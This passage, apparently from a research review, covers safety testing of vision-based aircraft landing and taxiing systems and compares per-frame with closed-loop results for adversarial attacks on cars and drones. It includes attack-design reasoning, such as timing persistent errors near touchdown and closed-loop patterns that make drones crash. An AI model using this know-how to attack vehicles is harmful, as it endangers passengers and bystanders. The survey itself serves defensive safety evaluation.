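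*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* uses a program called Breach to search for failures. In one set of tests, the autopilot received the aircraft's true state, and Breach added noise to one quantity at a time. The team raised the noise limit until Breach found a failure, allowing it only five attempts at each level. If one in five noise patterns caused a failure and Breach picked patterns at random, five attempts would miss the problem a third of the time. A directed search may do better, but it can still miss failures.

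A failure also matters less if it takes an absurdly unlikely gust to cause it. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. Julian and colleagues define the reward as

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run has reached a failure} \\ \log p(a) & \text{for a disturbance } a \text{ while the run continues} \\ -\alpha - \beta d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \end{cases}$$

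Here $p(a)$ is the likelihood of the disturbance and $d$ measures how far the run ended from a failure. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are large, so the program learns to prioritize causing a failure over making it more likely. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so the most likely failing sequence has the highest total.

Julian and colleagues tested a simulated Cessna that taxied at 5 m/s and took one image per second. They assumed the size of each image disturbance follows a bell curve, so small disturbances are more likely than large ones. A disturbance of $\delta$ standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by $\delta^2/2$ compared with no disturbance. Ten disturbances of one standard deviation lower it by 5 in total, while a single disturbance of four standard deviations lowers it by 8. The search therefore tends to favour small, persistent errors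 over a single large one when both cause a failure.

The images were only 8 by 16 pixels, but there were still too many combinations of pixel changes to try them all, so the search chose only the direction of the error and how much any pixel could change. A separate tool then calculated how far changes within that limit could move the network's output. One version of the search built a tree of possible sequences of these choices and spent more runs on the promising branches. It found sequences that steered the aircraft off the taxiway, although the controller had performed well in 400 random runs without disturbances.

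*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification search methods tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe, and leave others unexplored. They also don't measure how often failures happen.

Importance sampling can estimate that rate with fewer runs. It simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur and gives those runs less weight to compensate. If a certain wind occurs in one approach in 10,000 but in half of the simulated runs, each failure in that wind counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss and Kochenderfer, 2023) combines importance sampling with a model that predicts where failures are likely and improves after each test. Moss and Kochenderfer tried the method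 on several problems, including a neural network that detects runways, and needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than with the methods they compared it with.

Subset simulation instead breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It might first find the 10% of landings that come closest to a limit, then generate similar landings and find the closest 10% of those. Six such steps reach a probability of one in a million. At 1,000 runs per step, that takes about 6,000 runs instead of three million. *Efficient estimation of probability of exceeding performance limits* describes how a team at the Technical University of Munich used this method to test the automatic landing system of a DA42 light aircraft against the CS-AWO limits. The result is an estimate with sampling error, so it doesn't give the same guarantee as three million landings without a failure.

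## What have closed-loop studies of landing and taxiing aircraft found?

As of December 2026, searches had found no published study that reported where a fixed-wing aircraft touched down after flying the whole approach with an adversarial patch in view of its learned runway detector. Companies may have run such tests privately. The public evidence comes from simulations of camera-guided landings without an attacker, taxiing with and without disturbed images, and landings under false radio guidance.

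### Tolerable errors on a simulated approach

*Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, from the University of Michigan, tested the last 800 m of a Beechcraft Baron 58's approach to Ann Arbor airport in X-Plane. The noise tests described earlier showed how much error the autopilot could tolerate. The table compares those limits with the vision software's errors on an ordinary approach.

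| Quantity | Largest noise without a failure | Mean error of the vision software |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 6.5 m | 0.28 m |
| Distance to the threshold | 15% of the distance | 4.4 m |
| Height | 16% of the height | 0.69 m |
| Heading | 2.5° | 0.04° |
| Bank angle | 2° | 0.07° |
| Pitch angle | 6° | 0.06° |

The sideways tolerance is 23 times the mean error, and the angle margins are also wide. Camera-guided approaches that started on the glide path broke none of the rules, as one would have predicted from the per-frame pose error.

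For distance and height, the averages are less informative because the tolerances shrink during the approach. A tolerance of 15% is 120 m at the start but 3 m when the aircraft is 20 m from the threshold, which is less than the mean error of 4.4 m. The team judged that the errors stayed within the tolerances. The errors probably shrink near the runway, but an average over the whole approach cannot show whether they do. Taking the height from the aircraft's barometer, which an attack on the images would not affect, cut the mean height error to 0.03 m.

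The 6.5 m figure does not show how far from the centreline an aircraft can safely land. The rule at risk from this noise was the 3-knot (1.5 m/s) limit on sideways speed, because the noise made the autopilot correct too briskly. An aircraft that smoothly followed a constant 6.5 m bias would arrive 6.5 m from the centreline without breaking any rule. The tolerances also apply to one error at a time. Misplaced runway corners can change the position, height and heading estimates together, and the combination might break a rule even if each error was within its tolerance.

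The team next started the aircraft at 441 combinations of sideways and vertical offset from the glide path. With the true state as input, the aircraft met the rules from offsets of up to about 6 m on one side and 7 m on the other, and from 9 m below the path to 8 m above it. With the camera, the limits were 4 m and 6 m sideways, and 7 m below to 6 m above. If both safe regions are treated as rectangles, the one with the camera is about 41% smaller. Safe and unsafe starting points were also mixed together along its boundary.

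Some of these failures came from feedback between the aircraft's movement and the camera's view. The aircraft swung so much that the runway left the image, and the vision software could no longer give a sensible position estimate. The software's average error on a normal approach would not have predicted this, because the images that caused the failure appear only after the aircraft starts swinging.

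The simulation had no wind and ended at a height of about 5 m, so it did not measure touchdown. It also favored the vision software. The network that located the runway was trained on 450 images from the same simulator, and the software found the corners by comparing each image with reference views from the ideal approach to the same runway.

### Perception contracts and changing light

Unlike the Michigan tests, *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) varied the light. Its simulated aircraft starts 2,300 m from the touchdown point at a height of 120 m. A neural network finds the runway's keypoints, and PnP computes the aircraft's pose from them. To pass, the aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown area. It flies at only 10 m/s, less than a third of a light aircraft's approach speed, so it has an unusually long time to correct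 an error.

It is impractical to work out what the network would do with every possible image, so the team describes the errors of the vision software instead. A perception contract gives, for each true state $x$ of the aircraft, the range of estimates that the software may produce:

$$M(x) = \{\hat{y} : |\hat{y} - M_c(x)| \le M_r(x)\}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the estimate, $M_c(x)$ is the centre of the permitted range and $M_r(x)$ is its half-width. For example, a contract might permit sideways errors of up to 4 m at 1,000 m from the runway and up to 1 m at 200 m.

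A contract has to meet two conditions, conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the software's estimates fall within the permitted range. Correctness means that the aircraft stays inside its boxes whatever estimates it receives from that range. Correctness therefore also covers biases, since the worst sequence of permitted errors may always point the same way. Widening the range makes conformance easier to achieve and correctness harder.

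The team's program looks for a contract that meets both. It samples aircraft states and lighting conditions, runs the vision software on the resulting images, and fits $M_c$ and $M_r$ so that the range contains a chosen share of the estimates. It calculates everywhere the aircraft could go under that contract. If some paths leave the boxes, the program splits the starting positions into smaller groups, drops the lighting conditions with large errors, and tries again. If all the paths from some group leave the boxes, it reports a counterexample.

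For one set of starting positions, the program found a contract after 12 rounds. Of the estimates it sampled in the remaining lighting conditions, 92.4% fell within the contract. With about 40,000 samples, the team's formula puts the true share at 91.5% or more, with 99.9% confidence:

$$p \ge \hat{p} - \sqrt{\frac{-\ln \delta}{2n}} = 0.924 - \sqrt{\frac{-\ln 0.001}{2 \times 40{,}000}} \approx 0.915$$

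Although 92.4% of the estimates conformed, the proof of safety applies only if all of them do, so 92.4% is not the probability of a safe landing. The aircraft would probably correct for the other 7.6% if they were scattered over the approach. But 7.6% of a 230-second approach is about 17 seconds, and an attacker would want those seconds to be consecutive and close to touchdown.

Li and colleagues therefore also flew the system with its real vision software. In the lighting conditions that the program had kept, all 30 runs from random starting positions met the requirement. In the conditions that it had removed, 8 of 10 runs broke the requirement. The samples are small, so the true failure rate in the kept conditions could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, but the difference between the two groups is far too large to be luck.

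The software's performance depended on both the brightness of the light and the angle of the sun. It did badly in most dim conditions and in very bright ones. It also failed in nearly normal light when the simulated sun was at an angle of about 14 to 23 degrees, because glare washed out the runway. With the sun at the same angle and much less background light, it worked reliably.

Per-frame errors could have identified many of the bad lighting conditions, and the program used them to decide which conditions to drop. They could not show how much error the aircraft could tolerate, because that depended on its motion and the size of the boxes. The conformance score also depended on which images were used. With the same software and contract, 98.6% of the estimates fell within the contract in the 30 safe runs, compared with 92.4% in the original sample.

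The team applied the same method to a drone flying through gates, where the contract covered only 72.4% of the sampled estimates. All 20 runs inside the accepted conditions still succeeded, and 19 of the 20 runs outside them failed. A conformance score from one system is therefore weak evidence about the safety of another.

Jia, a member of the team, had already built a simulator for this kind of testing. Jia's 2023 University of Illinois thesis, *A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing*, describes how a neural network's pose estimates steer a simulated aircraft, and uses complete runs to map the conditions in which the aircraft can operate safely.

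### Proofs for simplified landings

Unlike a simulation, which covers one starting state at a time, a mathematical proof can cover every starting state in a region. But the proof needs an exact formula for the image the camera records from each position. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) obtained one by simplifying the image to a runway of two straight lines in a black-and-white picture of 16 by 16 pixels. A pixel is white if a line crosses one of its edges.

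These crossing tests need only additions, multiplications by fixed numbers and the function $\max(x, 0)$, which are also the building blocks of many neural networks. The camera can therefore be modeled as a neural network whose weights are set by geometry instead of training. Joining it to the network that controls the aircraft gives a single network that converts the aircraft's state into a control command.

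The method divides the possible states into 4,096 small regions and then works backwards from the aircraft's motion. It calculates how much the command may vary within a region before the aircraft could reach a forbidden state:

$$\lVert N(c_i) - N(\zeta) \rVert \le \mu_{\max} \quad \text{for every state } \zeta \text{ in region } i$$

Here $N$ is the joined network, $c_i$ is the centre of the region and $\mu_{\max}$ is the largest safe variation. Existing software can check whether a network satisfies such a limit. Checking each region took 76 seconds on average, so all 4,096 would take about three and a half days.

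Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the controller satisfied the property they checked, but that property was narrow. It required only that the aircraft avoid one dangerous combination of position, height and pitch, and they checked it over 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 2 seconds of flight. The result does not establish that the aircraft would touch down on the runway. In their model, the aircraft flew at a constant speed and could change only its pitch, and there was no wind or image noise.

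More realistic images would make the calculation much larger, because the camera network needs 68 artificial neurons per pixel for each line. That is about 17,000 for a 16 by 16 image and 71 million for an image the size of those in LARD 2.0. An attacked image would also violate the proof's central assumption that the image depends only on the aircraft's position. A per-frame detection score could not have predicted the result, since the network outputs a pitch command and not a runway or a pose. The proof does use checks on small sets of images, but the limit for each check comes from the aircraft's motion.

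A later paper from the same laboratory, *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026), gives a guarantee for the pose estimate itself. The researchers trained a network to estimate a camera's pose from runway markings, using a model measuring 30 cm by 10 cm. They tested it on a grid of 5.8 million poses and then proved a limit on how much larger the error could be between grid points. For cameras 1.2 to 4 m from the markings, the position error cannot exceed 2.03 m as long as the image is close enough to the ideal one.

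A bound of this kind is useful in a closed loop because, in the teaching model of sideways control, errors that never exceed $B$ cannot push an aircraft more than $B$ from the centreline, whatever their timing. But this bound is much too loose for a landing. If everything were 100 times larger, with markings 30 m by 10 m seen from 120 to 400 m away, the bound would be about 200 m. The median error in tests was only 13 cm for the model markings, or 13 m at the larger scale.

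Conventional pose software had a smaller median error, about 2 cm for the best version, but it failed to produce a usable estimate for 11% of the poses, while the certified network always produced one. Santa Cruz and colleagues did not connect the network to a controller or fly a landing, so their guarantee applies only to individual frames. It also does not cover attacks that change more pixels than it allows.

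### Taxiing failures without an attacker

Researchers have studied taxiing in the closed loop far more thoroughly than landing, mostly with versions of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. Its neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A simple controller then steers the aircraft back towards the line.

*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) tested TaxiNet in X-Plane with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates test conditions and searches for failures. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Because the tests started up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course, the team gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 m and required it to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

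In more than 4,000 runs with random daylight, weather and starting positions, 55.2% met this requirement, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. The team then repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every one succeeded, so the network's errors had caused the failures.

Some causes were obvious. The network did badly in dim early-morning light, and the aircraft veered off altogether where another runway crossed the test runway and hid its markings. The afternoon failures were harder to explain because they happened in bright, clear weather. The team suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moved across the camera's view after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared.

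Retraining the network on new images helped:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New, from random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New, from evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New, with more from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The second and third networks met the requirement almost equally often, but the second left the runway more than six times as often as the third. Networks with similar pass rates can therefore differ in how severely they fail, even in closed-loop runs. The last network handled the intersection better but did worse than the two before it on most of the rest of the runway.

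A per-frame test could have revealed the problems with dim light, shadows and the intersection if its images had included those cases, but an average over mostly easy images would have hidden the problems. Even with a suitable test set, it would not have shown which errors took the aircraft a few metres from the line and which took it off the runway.

*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* calculates every combination of starting position and heading from which a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s will end up 10 m or more from the centreline. The method uses one image and one steering command for each of about a million combinations, then works backwards from the unsafe positions. This took 6.5 hours, whereas the team estimated that simulating a full run from every starting point would take 67.5 days.

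The map exposed failures from certain positions in the morning, when the network mistook a painted strip at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered the aircraft off. When the team covered the strip in the image with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied successfully. It also succeeded from the same starting position at night, when the strip was too dark for the network to detect. Elsewhere on the runway, the aircraft succeeded in the morning but failed at night because the real centreline was too dark.

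The side marking is a useful natural comparison for an attack study because it was a fixed pattern on the ground that caused a closed-loop failure, and removing it prevented that failure. The failure appeared on average once in 145 random simulated runs, so a study with 100 random runs would have about an even chance of missing it.

Per-frame errors did predict many of these failures when the team plotted the errors by position and heading. The places where the network made its largest errors closely matched the unsafe starting points near the runway edges. Averaging the errors into one score would have hidden where they occurred.

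### Disturbed images during taxiing

The taxiing experiment by Julian and colleagues comes closer to an attack because a search program chose the image disturbances. Twenty seconds into the 400 runs without disturbances, the simulated Cessna averaged 0.29 m from the centreline and was at most about 1 m away, with a heading error below 2 degrees.

Small image disturbances chosen to mislead the network moved the aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline. Random disturbances within the same size limit never moved it more than 5 m, even though the team tried 5,000 on each image and kept the one that changed the network's output most. A test with random image noise would therefore have made the controller look much safer than it was.

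The order of the disturbances also mattered. At one strength, pushing the steering in the same direction on every image did not take the aircraft off the taxiway, but a different sequence of the same strength did, by moving the aircraft first to the right and then sharply to the left. In another version of the test, the aircraft swung across the centreline in wider and wider arcs until it left the taxiway. In a system that overshoots, errors that change direction at the right rate can do more damage than a constant bias because each one adds to the overshoot.

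The result also depended on where the aircraft crossed the centreline. When the team replayed the same disturbance strategy from different points along the taxiway, the aircraft reached the edge if it crossed in a gap between the painted dashes and stayed on the taxiway if it crossed elsewhere. The network was apparently easier to mislead when it had no dash to follow.

A per-frame score would not have predicted these outcomes, because the same limit on changes to each image led to a safe run or a failure depending on the sequence and the starting point. The images were tiny and the search had full access to the network, so the experiment does not show how easily anyone could disturb a real aircraft.

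### Turning image errors into failure probabilities

When only per-frame errors are available, a simple model can estimate their effect on the aircraft. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues built one for TaxiNet in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They sorted the aircraft's position into five bands, from far left to far right, and its heading into three. They then counted how often the network put 11,108 test images into the correct band. A table of such counts is called a confusion matrix.

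Each row of the matrix gives probabilities. The aircraft pointed straight ahead in 7,035 images, and the network recognized this in 4,748 of them, so the model uses

$$P(\text{estimate is straight} \mid \text{aircraft is straight}) = \frac{4{,}748}{7{,}035} = 0.675$$

At each step the model draws an estimate using these probabilities, selects a steering command and moves the aircraft to a new band. Summing over all possible sequences gives the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 m from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The calculation takes less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps, far less time than thousands of simulated runs would take.

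The team also added a run-time guard that checks for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If the guard finds one, the system discards the estimate and takes another image. After a set number of consecutive rejections, the system stops or switches to a safe mode.

| | All images | Images that passed the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 11,108 | 9,125 (82.1%) |
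| Position in the right band | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading in the right band | 70.0% | 76% |

The guard made the network only slightly more accurate, but it lowered the model's probability of failure. It rarely brought the aircraft to a stop, because in the model each image passes or fails independently of the previous ones. With a limit of ten rejections, the probability of an immediate stop would be 0.179 to the power of ten, or about 3 in 100 million. On a real taxiway, the next image would usually show the same shadow or marking and might well be rejected for the same reason.

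The same assumption affects the estimated risk of leaving the taxiway. When the aircraft was far to the left, the network placed it in the centre in 38% of images. Five such errors in a row have a probability of 0.8% if they are independent, but the probability could be close to 38% if a single lasting shadow causes them all. So this model predicts closed-loop safety from per-frame scores only when errors are independent from frame to frame.

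An attack would also change the probabilities. The network confused the left side of the centreline with the right in only 8 test images, so the model assigns such mistakes a very low probability. An attacker would try to cause these mistakes because they would steer the aircraft directly away from the centreline. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their analysis assumes the images in operation come from the same distribution as the test images.

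### What taxiing leaves out

Taxiing resembles landing in its sideways control, since the network estimates an offset and the controller steers to remove it. Taxiing is otherwise much easier because it has no glide path, flare or sink rate at touchdown, so the taxiing studies cannot show how an error in height affects a landing. A taxiing aircraft can also stop when the network fails, while an aircraft on approach has to keep flying.

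Speed also makes a large difference. In a 10-second disturbance, an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s covers 50 m, while an airliner on approach covers 700 m. During taxiing, the camera sees the pavement just ahead, and the centreline stays large and clear. On approach, the runway grows from a few pixels wide until it fills much of the image, so a pattern on the ground may be too small to matter until late in the descent.

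The ground roll after touchdown is the part of landing most like taxiing, but the aircraft begins it at about 14 times taxiing speed. A steering error that would slowly take a taxiing aircraft off the pavement could take a landing aircraft off it within seconds. None of the TaxiNet studies described here tested that speed.

### False radio guidance at touchdown

The most similar published attack with results at touchdown targeted radio guidance rather than a camera. In *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019) fed false instrument landing system (ILS) guidance to the automatic landing function in X-Plane. The simulated aircraft consistently touched down in the wrong place, with offsets from 18 m to over 50 m.

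If these are sideways distances from the centreline, even the smallest is serious. With an outer wheel 4 m from the middle of the aircraft, an 18 m offset puts that wheel 22 m from the centreline, beyond EASA's 21 m limit and half a metre from the edge of a 45 m wide runway. At 50 m, the whole aircraft is off the runway. The same distances measured along the runway would usually be harmless.

This experiment used no images, so detection rate and IoU don't apply. The closest equivalent to a per-frame score is the error in the guidance signal at a given moment, which would have predicted the outcome well here. The false guidance stayed consistent throughout the approach, so the autopilot had time to settle on the wrong path and no correct signal to bring it back. Lanman's simulations of microwave landing guidance had shown the same behaviour with much smaller biases.

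The study by Sathaye and colleagues supports one part of the argument about camera attacks, that an automatic landing system will follow a steady false position down to the ground. It does not address the other part, that a pattern in the scene can produce such a steady error. A radio signal can mislead a receiver kilometres from the runway, where a pattern on the ground would be too small for the camera to make out. If a patch began to work only in the last kilometre before touchdown, an airliner would have about 14 seconds to drift off course.

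## Do attacks that succeed frame by frame also succeed in the closed loop?

Attacks that succeed frame by frame often fail in the closed loop. Researchers have tested the same attacks both ways on self-driving cars and drones, but the published work on landing lacks this comparison. In one test, attacks hid a stop sign from the detector in up to 71% of images, yet the simulated car stopped every time. Redesigning the attacks raised this figure by only three percentage points, but the car then ran the sign in nine runs out of ten.

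### Hidden stop signs and a car that still stops

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They paired three published attacks (RP2, SIB and FTE) with four detectors. They printed full-size stop signs, filmed them from the angle at which a driver would see them at the roadside, and measured how often each detector found the sign in nine distance ranges between 45 m and 4 m.

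The team then ran a complete driving system in a simulator, with a tracker, a planner and controllers for steering and speed. The simulator supplied the sign's true position as a detection, which the program randomly deleted at the rate measured for that distance. The car drove at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs per condition. The table averages the missed detections over the nine stretches, and the figures for clean signs are calculated from the study's detection rates.

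| Detector and attack | Clean sign missed | Attacked sign missed | Runs in which the car passed the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 66% | 71% | 0% |
| YOLOv3, SIB | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 44% | 53% | 0% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 26% | 41% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 0% | 5% | 0% |

Part of the gap between the two measures arises because the frame score counts every missed sign as a success for the attack. YOLOv2 could not find even a clean sign from more than 20 m away, so the attack that "succeeded" in 71% of images raised the miss rate by only 5 percentage points.

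The tracker accounts for much of the rest. It stores a sign after several detections and drops it only after a run of misses. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to stop, and YOLOv3 still detected the SIB sign in 90% of images from 15 to 20 m away. In one setting the team tested, the tracker drops a sign after six misses in a row. The chance that any given six images are all misses is less than one in a million.

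This calculation and the simulator both treat misses as independent, as the TaxiNet failure model does, so a real car might lose track of the sign more easily than the simulated one. Each zero in the table also comes from only ten runs per speed.

The result also depended on how hard the car braked. At 35 mph, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² stops in 20 m, but one that brakes at 3.4 m/s² needs 36 m. At that distance, the FTE attack hid the sign from YOLOv5 almost completely. With the gentler braking, the unmodified attack caused violations in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another, although the frame score was the same in every case.

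The finding also did not extend to pedestrians. An earlier attack that hides a person from the detector, used without any redesign, caused collisions in 47% of runs on average. The rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector and the speed.

### Images at the distances that matter

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the stop-sign attacks to account for the car's behaviour, concentrating on the distances at which the car must see the sign to stop. The violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. The table leaves out speeds at which the car sometimes ran even a clean sign.

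| Detector and version of the attack | Missed, all distances | Missed, critical distances | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv2, partly redesigned | 74.2% | 54.7% | 90% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv2, fully redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLOv3, original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph |
| YOLOv3, fully redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
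| YOLOv5, original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% at all three speeds |
| YOLOv5, fully redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The partly redesigned YOLOv2 attack is the clearest case. It did worse than the original within 5 m of the sign, where the car could no longer stop anyway, but between 15 and 20 m it raised the share of missed signs from 65% to 99%. The average over all distances changed little because the loss at close range offset much of the gain.

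Scoring only the frames at the critical distances would have predicted the outcomes much better. But finding those distances requires knowing the car's speed, its braking and the tracker's settings, which the images don't contain.

### How often researchers test the whole vehicle

Most studies of attacks on self-driving cars have not made this comparison. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 53 papers on attacks and defences, most of them published between 2017 and 2021. It counted 63 entries because some papers covered several components. Of these entries, 90.5% evaluated the component under attack, but only 25.4% evaluated the effect on the vehicle. For camera-based object detection, the most studied component, only 7.4% evaluated the effect on the vehicle.

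Cost is one reason, since a self-driving test car cost about $250,000. Habit may be another. Every attack study in an earlier review of drone security had tested the whole system.

No newer survey seems to have repeated the count. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes fast growth and analyses 21 further papers, mostly on attacks against image processing in simulators. It selected papers that tested the whole system, so it cannot show what share of the field does. Shared tools have made such tests easier. For example, *MetAdv* (2025), a closed-loop testing platform, includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks.

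### Attacks designed without the loop

An attack can also fail because its designers assumed that the vehicle would not react. *ADV3D* (2023), from the self-driving company Waabi, tested this with 100 recorded highway scenes. The driving systems used lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) instead of cameras. To disturb the system as much as possible, a search program changed the shape of the nearest vehicle ahead, staying within the range of real vehicle shapes.

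In the open-loop version of the search, the self-driving vehicle followed its recorded path whatever it detected, while in the closed-loop version it could brake and steer in response. The researchers then tested the shapes from both searches in the closed loop. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a rough ride.

| Driving system and shapes | Perception score | Jerk (m/s³) |
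|---|---|---|
| System A, original | 88.2 | 0.331 |
| System A, designed in open loop | 88.3 | 0.337 |
| System A, designed in closed loop | 80.1 | 0.401 |
| System B, original | 83.1 | 0.315 |
| System B, designed in open loop | 85.7 | 0.424 |
| System B, designed in closed loop | 78.8 | 0.431 |

For system A, the shapes designed without the loop raised jerk by only 2% once the vehicle could react, compared with 21% for the closed-loop shapes.

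System B is a partial exception. The open-loop shapes slightly improved its perception score, yet jerk rose by 35%, almost as much as with the closed-loop shapes. These shapes would have seemed harmless to someone who looked only at perception. The harm in both systems was mainly a less comfortable ride, so the experiment provides little evidence about crashes.

### Modest image errors with large effects

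A system's memory can also help the attacker. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

The team traced part of the difference to a design in which the car, after recognizing a sign, remembers it until the car has passed the sign. An attack that hides a real sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could recognize it, while an attack that shows a false sign needs to succeed only once.

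Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to recognize a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of hiding it all 20 times. A false sign that fools the car 10% of the time has an 88% chance of fooling it at least once. The false sign is much more likely to affect the car, despite its far lower success rate per frame.

Persistence matters more for an attack on a drone that follows a person. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, presented in February 2026) attacks drones that judge their distance from the size of the person in the image. If the tracker locks on to a smaller region, the drone flies closer until that region looks as large as the person did. With a region half the person's height, a drone that started 12 m away stops at 6 m. For the drone to reach 0.5 m, close enough to crash, the region has to shrink to one twenty-fourth of the person's height.

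The frame score was the share of images in which the tracked region shrank enough, averaged over a range of thresholds. On one tracker, the pattern designed without regard to the drone's movement scored 44.3% and always brought the drone within 6 m, but never to crash distance. A version designed for the closed loop scored 50.8% and brought the drone to crash distance from all seven starting points. Its effect grew as the drone approached, so the drone kept moving closer.

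On a second tracker, the frame score rose from 42.0% to 78.7% and the outcome changed in the same way. The average over all four trackers was only 53.6%, yet every physical test ended in a crash. The drone did not fly freely in these tests, however. For safety, a person carried it forward until the tracked region returned to its original size, so the tests left out delay, overshoot and wind.

The team also flew three commercial drones, ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, but never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir, which follow from about 2 m away, crashed in six and eight flights respectively. Only one of the printed patterns worked on these drones, and its average frame score on trackers it was not designed for was 18%. The commercial drones use different trackers from the ones behind that score, so the comparison is inexact, but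 a low score on other networks did not rule out frequent crashes.

Gaps between attacked images do not always protect a vehicle either. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked the cameras of two simulated cars whose networks turn sensor readings directly into driving decisions. The driving score fell by up to 99%, even though the cars' other sensors still gave correct readings. Attacking images only at intervals was enough to cause catastrophic failures. After one bad decision, such a car may be in a position from which it does not recover, even if later images are clean.

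The score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations, so a low score does not necessarily mean the car crashed. A car that gets stuck after 1% of the route loses 99% of its score without hitting anything. The tests also used only one route, which was 1,130 m long.

*ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop attacks on driving models that produce written reasoning along with a planned path. Attacks on the path succeeded in 72% of cases against one model and 48% against a later version. Some drives were unsafe even without an attack, and in those the attacks tended to make the car leave its lane or the road sooner, which a simple count of failures would miss.

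### Steering errors on real hardware

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) measured the effects of attacks on a small robot vehicle following a track at 1 to 2 m/s. Each run had 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds of attack, with ten runs per attack. The table gives the average change in the steering command, in the vehicle's own units, and the drop in images processed per second.

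| Attack | Change in steering | Fall in image rate |
|---|---|---|
| False lane lines projected on the track | 0.27 | 4% |
| Image changes computed during the drive | 0.42 | 69% |
| Dropped images | under 0.1 | 75% |

Computing the image changes on the vehicle slowed its processor so much that the delay acted as a second attack, which a test on stored images would not show.

Dropping images hardly changed the steering, but the vehicle was moving at about walking pace. At 7.5 images per second, down from 30, it would travel about 20 cm between images, while an airliner on approach would travel almost 10 m. Nguyen and colleagues also measured the steering command, not the vehicle's path, so their figures do not show how often it would have left the road.

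### A 252 m position error and a 70 m fall

*Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones* (Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) tested a false moving scene on a screen against ORB-SLAM3, software that estimates a camera's movement from how its surroundings shift in the image. In the camera-only test, the software's position estimate moved by up to 252 m. In a full simulation, the drone ended up about 70 m too low, though the paper's conclusion gives about 60 m.

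It would be wrong to infer that the control loop removed almost three-quarters of the error, because the two tests measured different things:

| | Camera-only test | Simulated flight |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure measures | Error in the estimated position | True change in height |
| Camera | Real, fixed in place | Simulated, moving towards the screen |
| Distance to the screen | 0.8 m | 60 m at the start |
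| Duration | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Pattern on the screen | The one with the largest measured error | A different one |

The fixed camera faced the false scene for the full 30 seconds. For the drone, the screen at first filled only a small part of the view. If the drone accelerated at 1 m/s² to its limit of 5 m/s, it would have reached the screen after about 15 seconds. Smaller screens also caused smaller deviations.

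The 70 m figure is also physically impossible. The drone started on the floor of a simulated warehouse and was supposed to fly at a height of 3 m, so a fall to 70 m below its starting point would take it through the floor. A real drone would have crashed after falling 3 m. The simulation is therefore evidence that the attack could cause a crash, but not of the size of the deviation. It also used a simplified drone with no other sensors to correct the camera.

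The direction of the error does carry over to other vehicles. The software overestimated the drone's height, so the controller flew it down. The same error would make an autopilot descend below the glide path.

### What carries over to a landing

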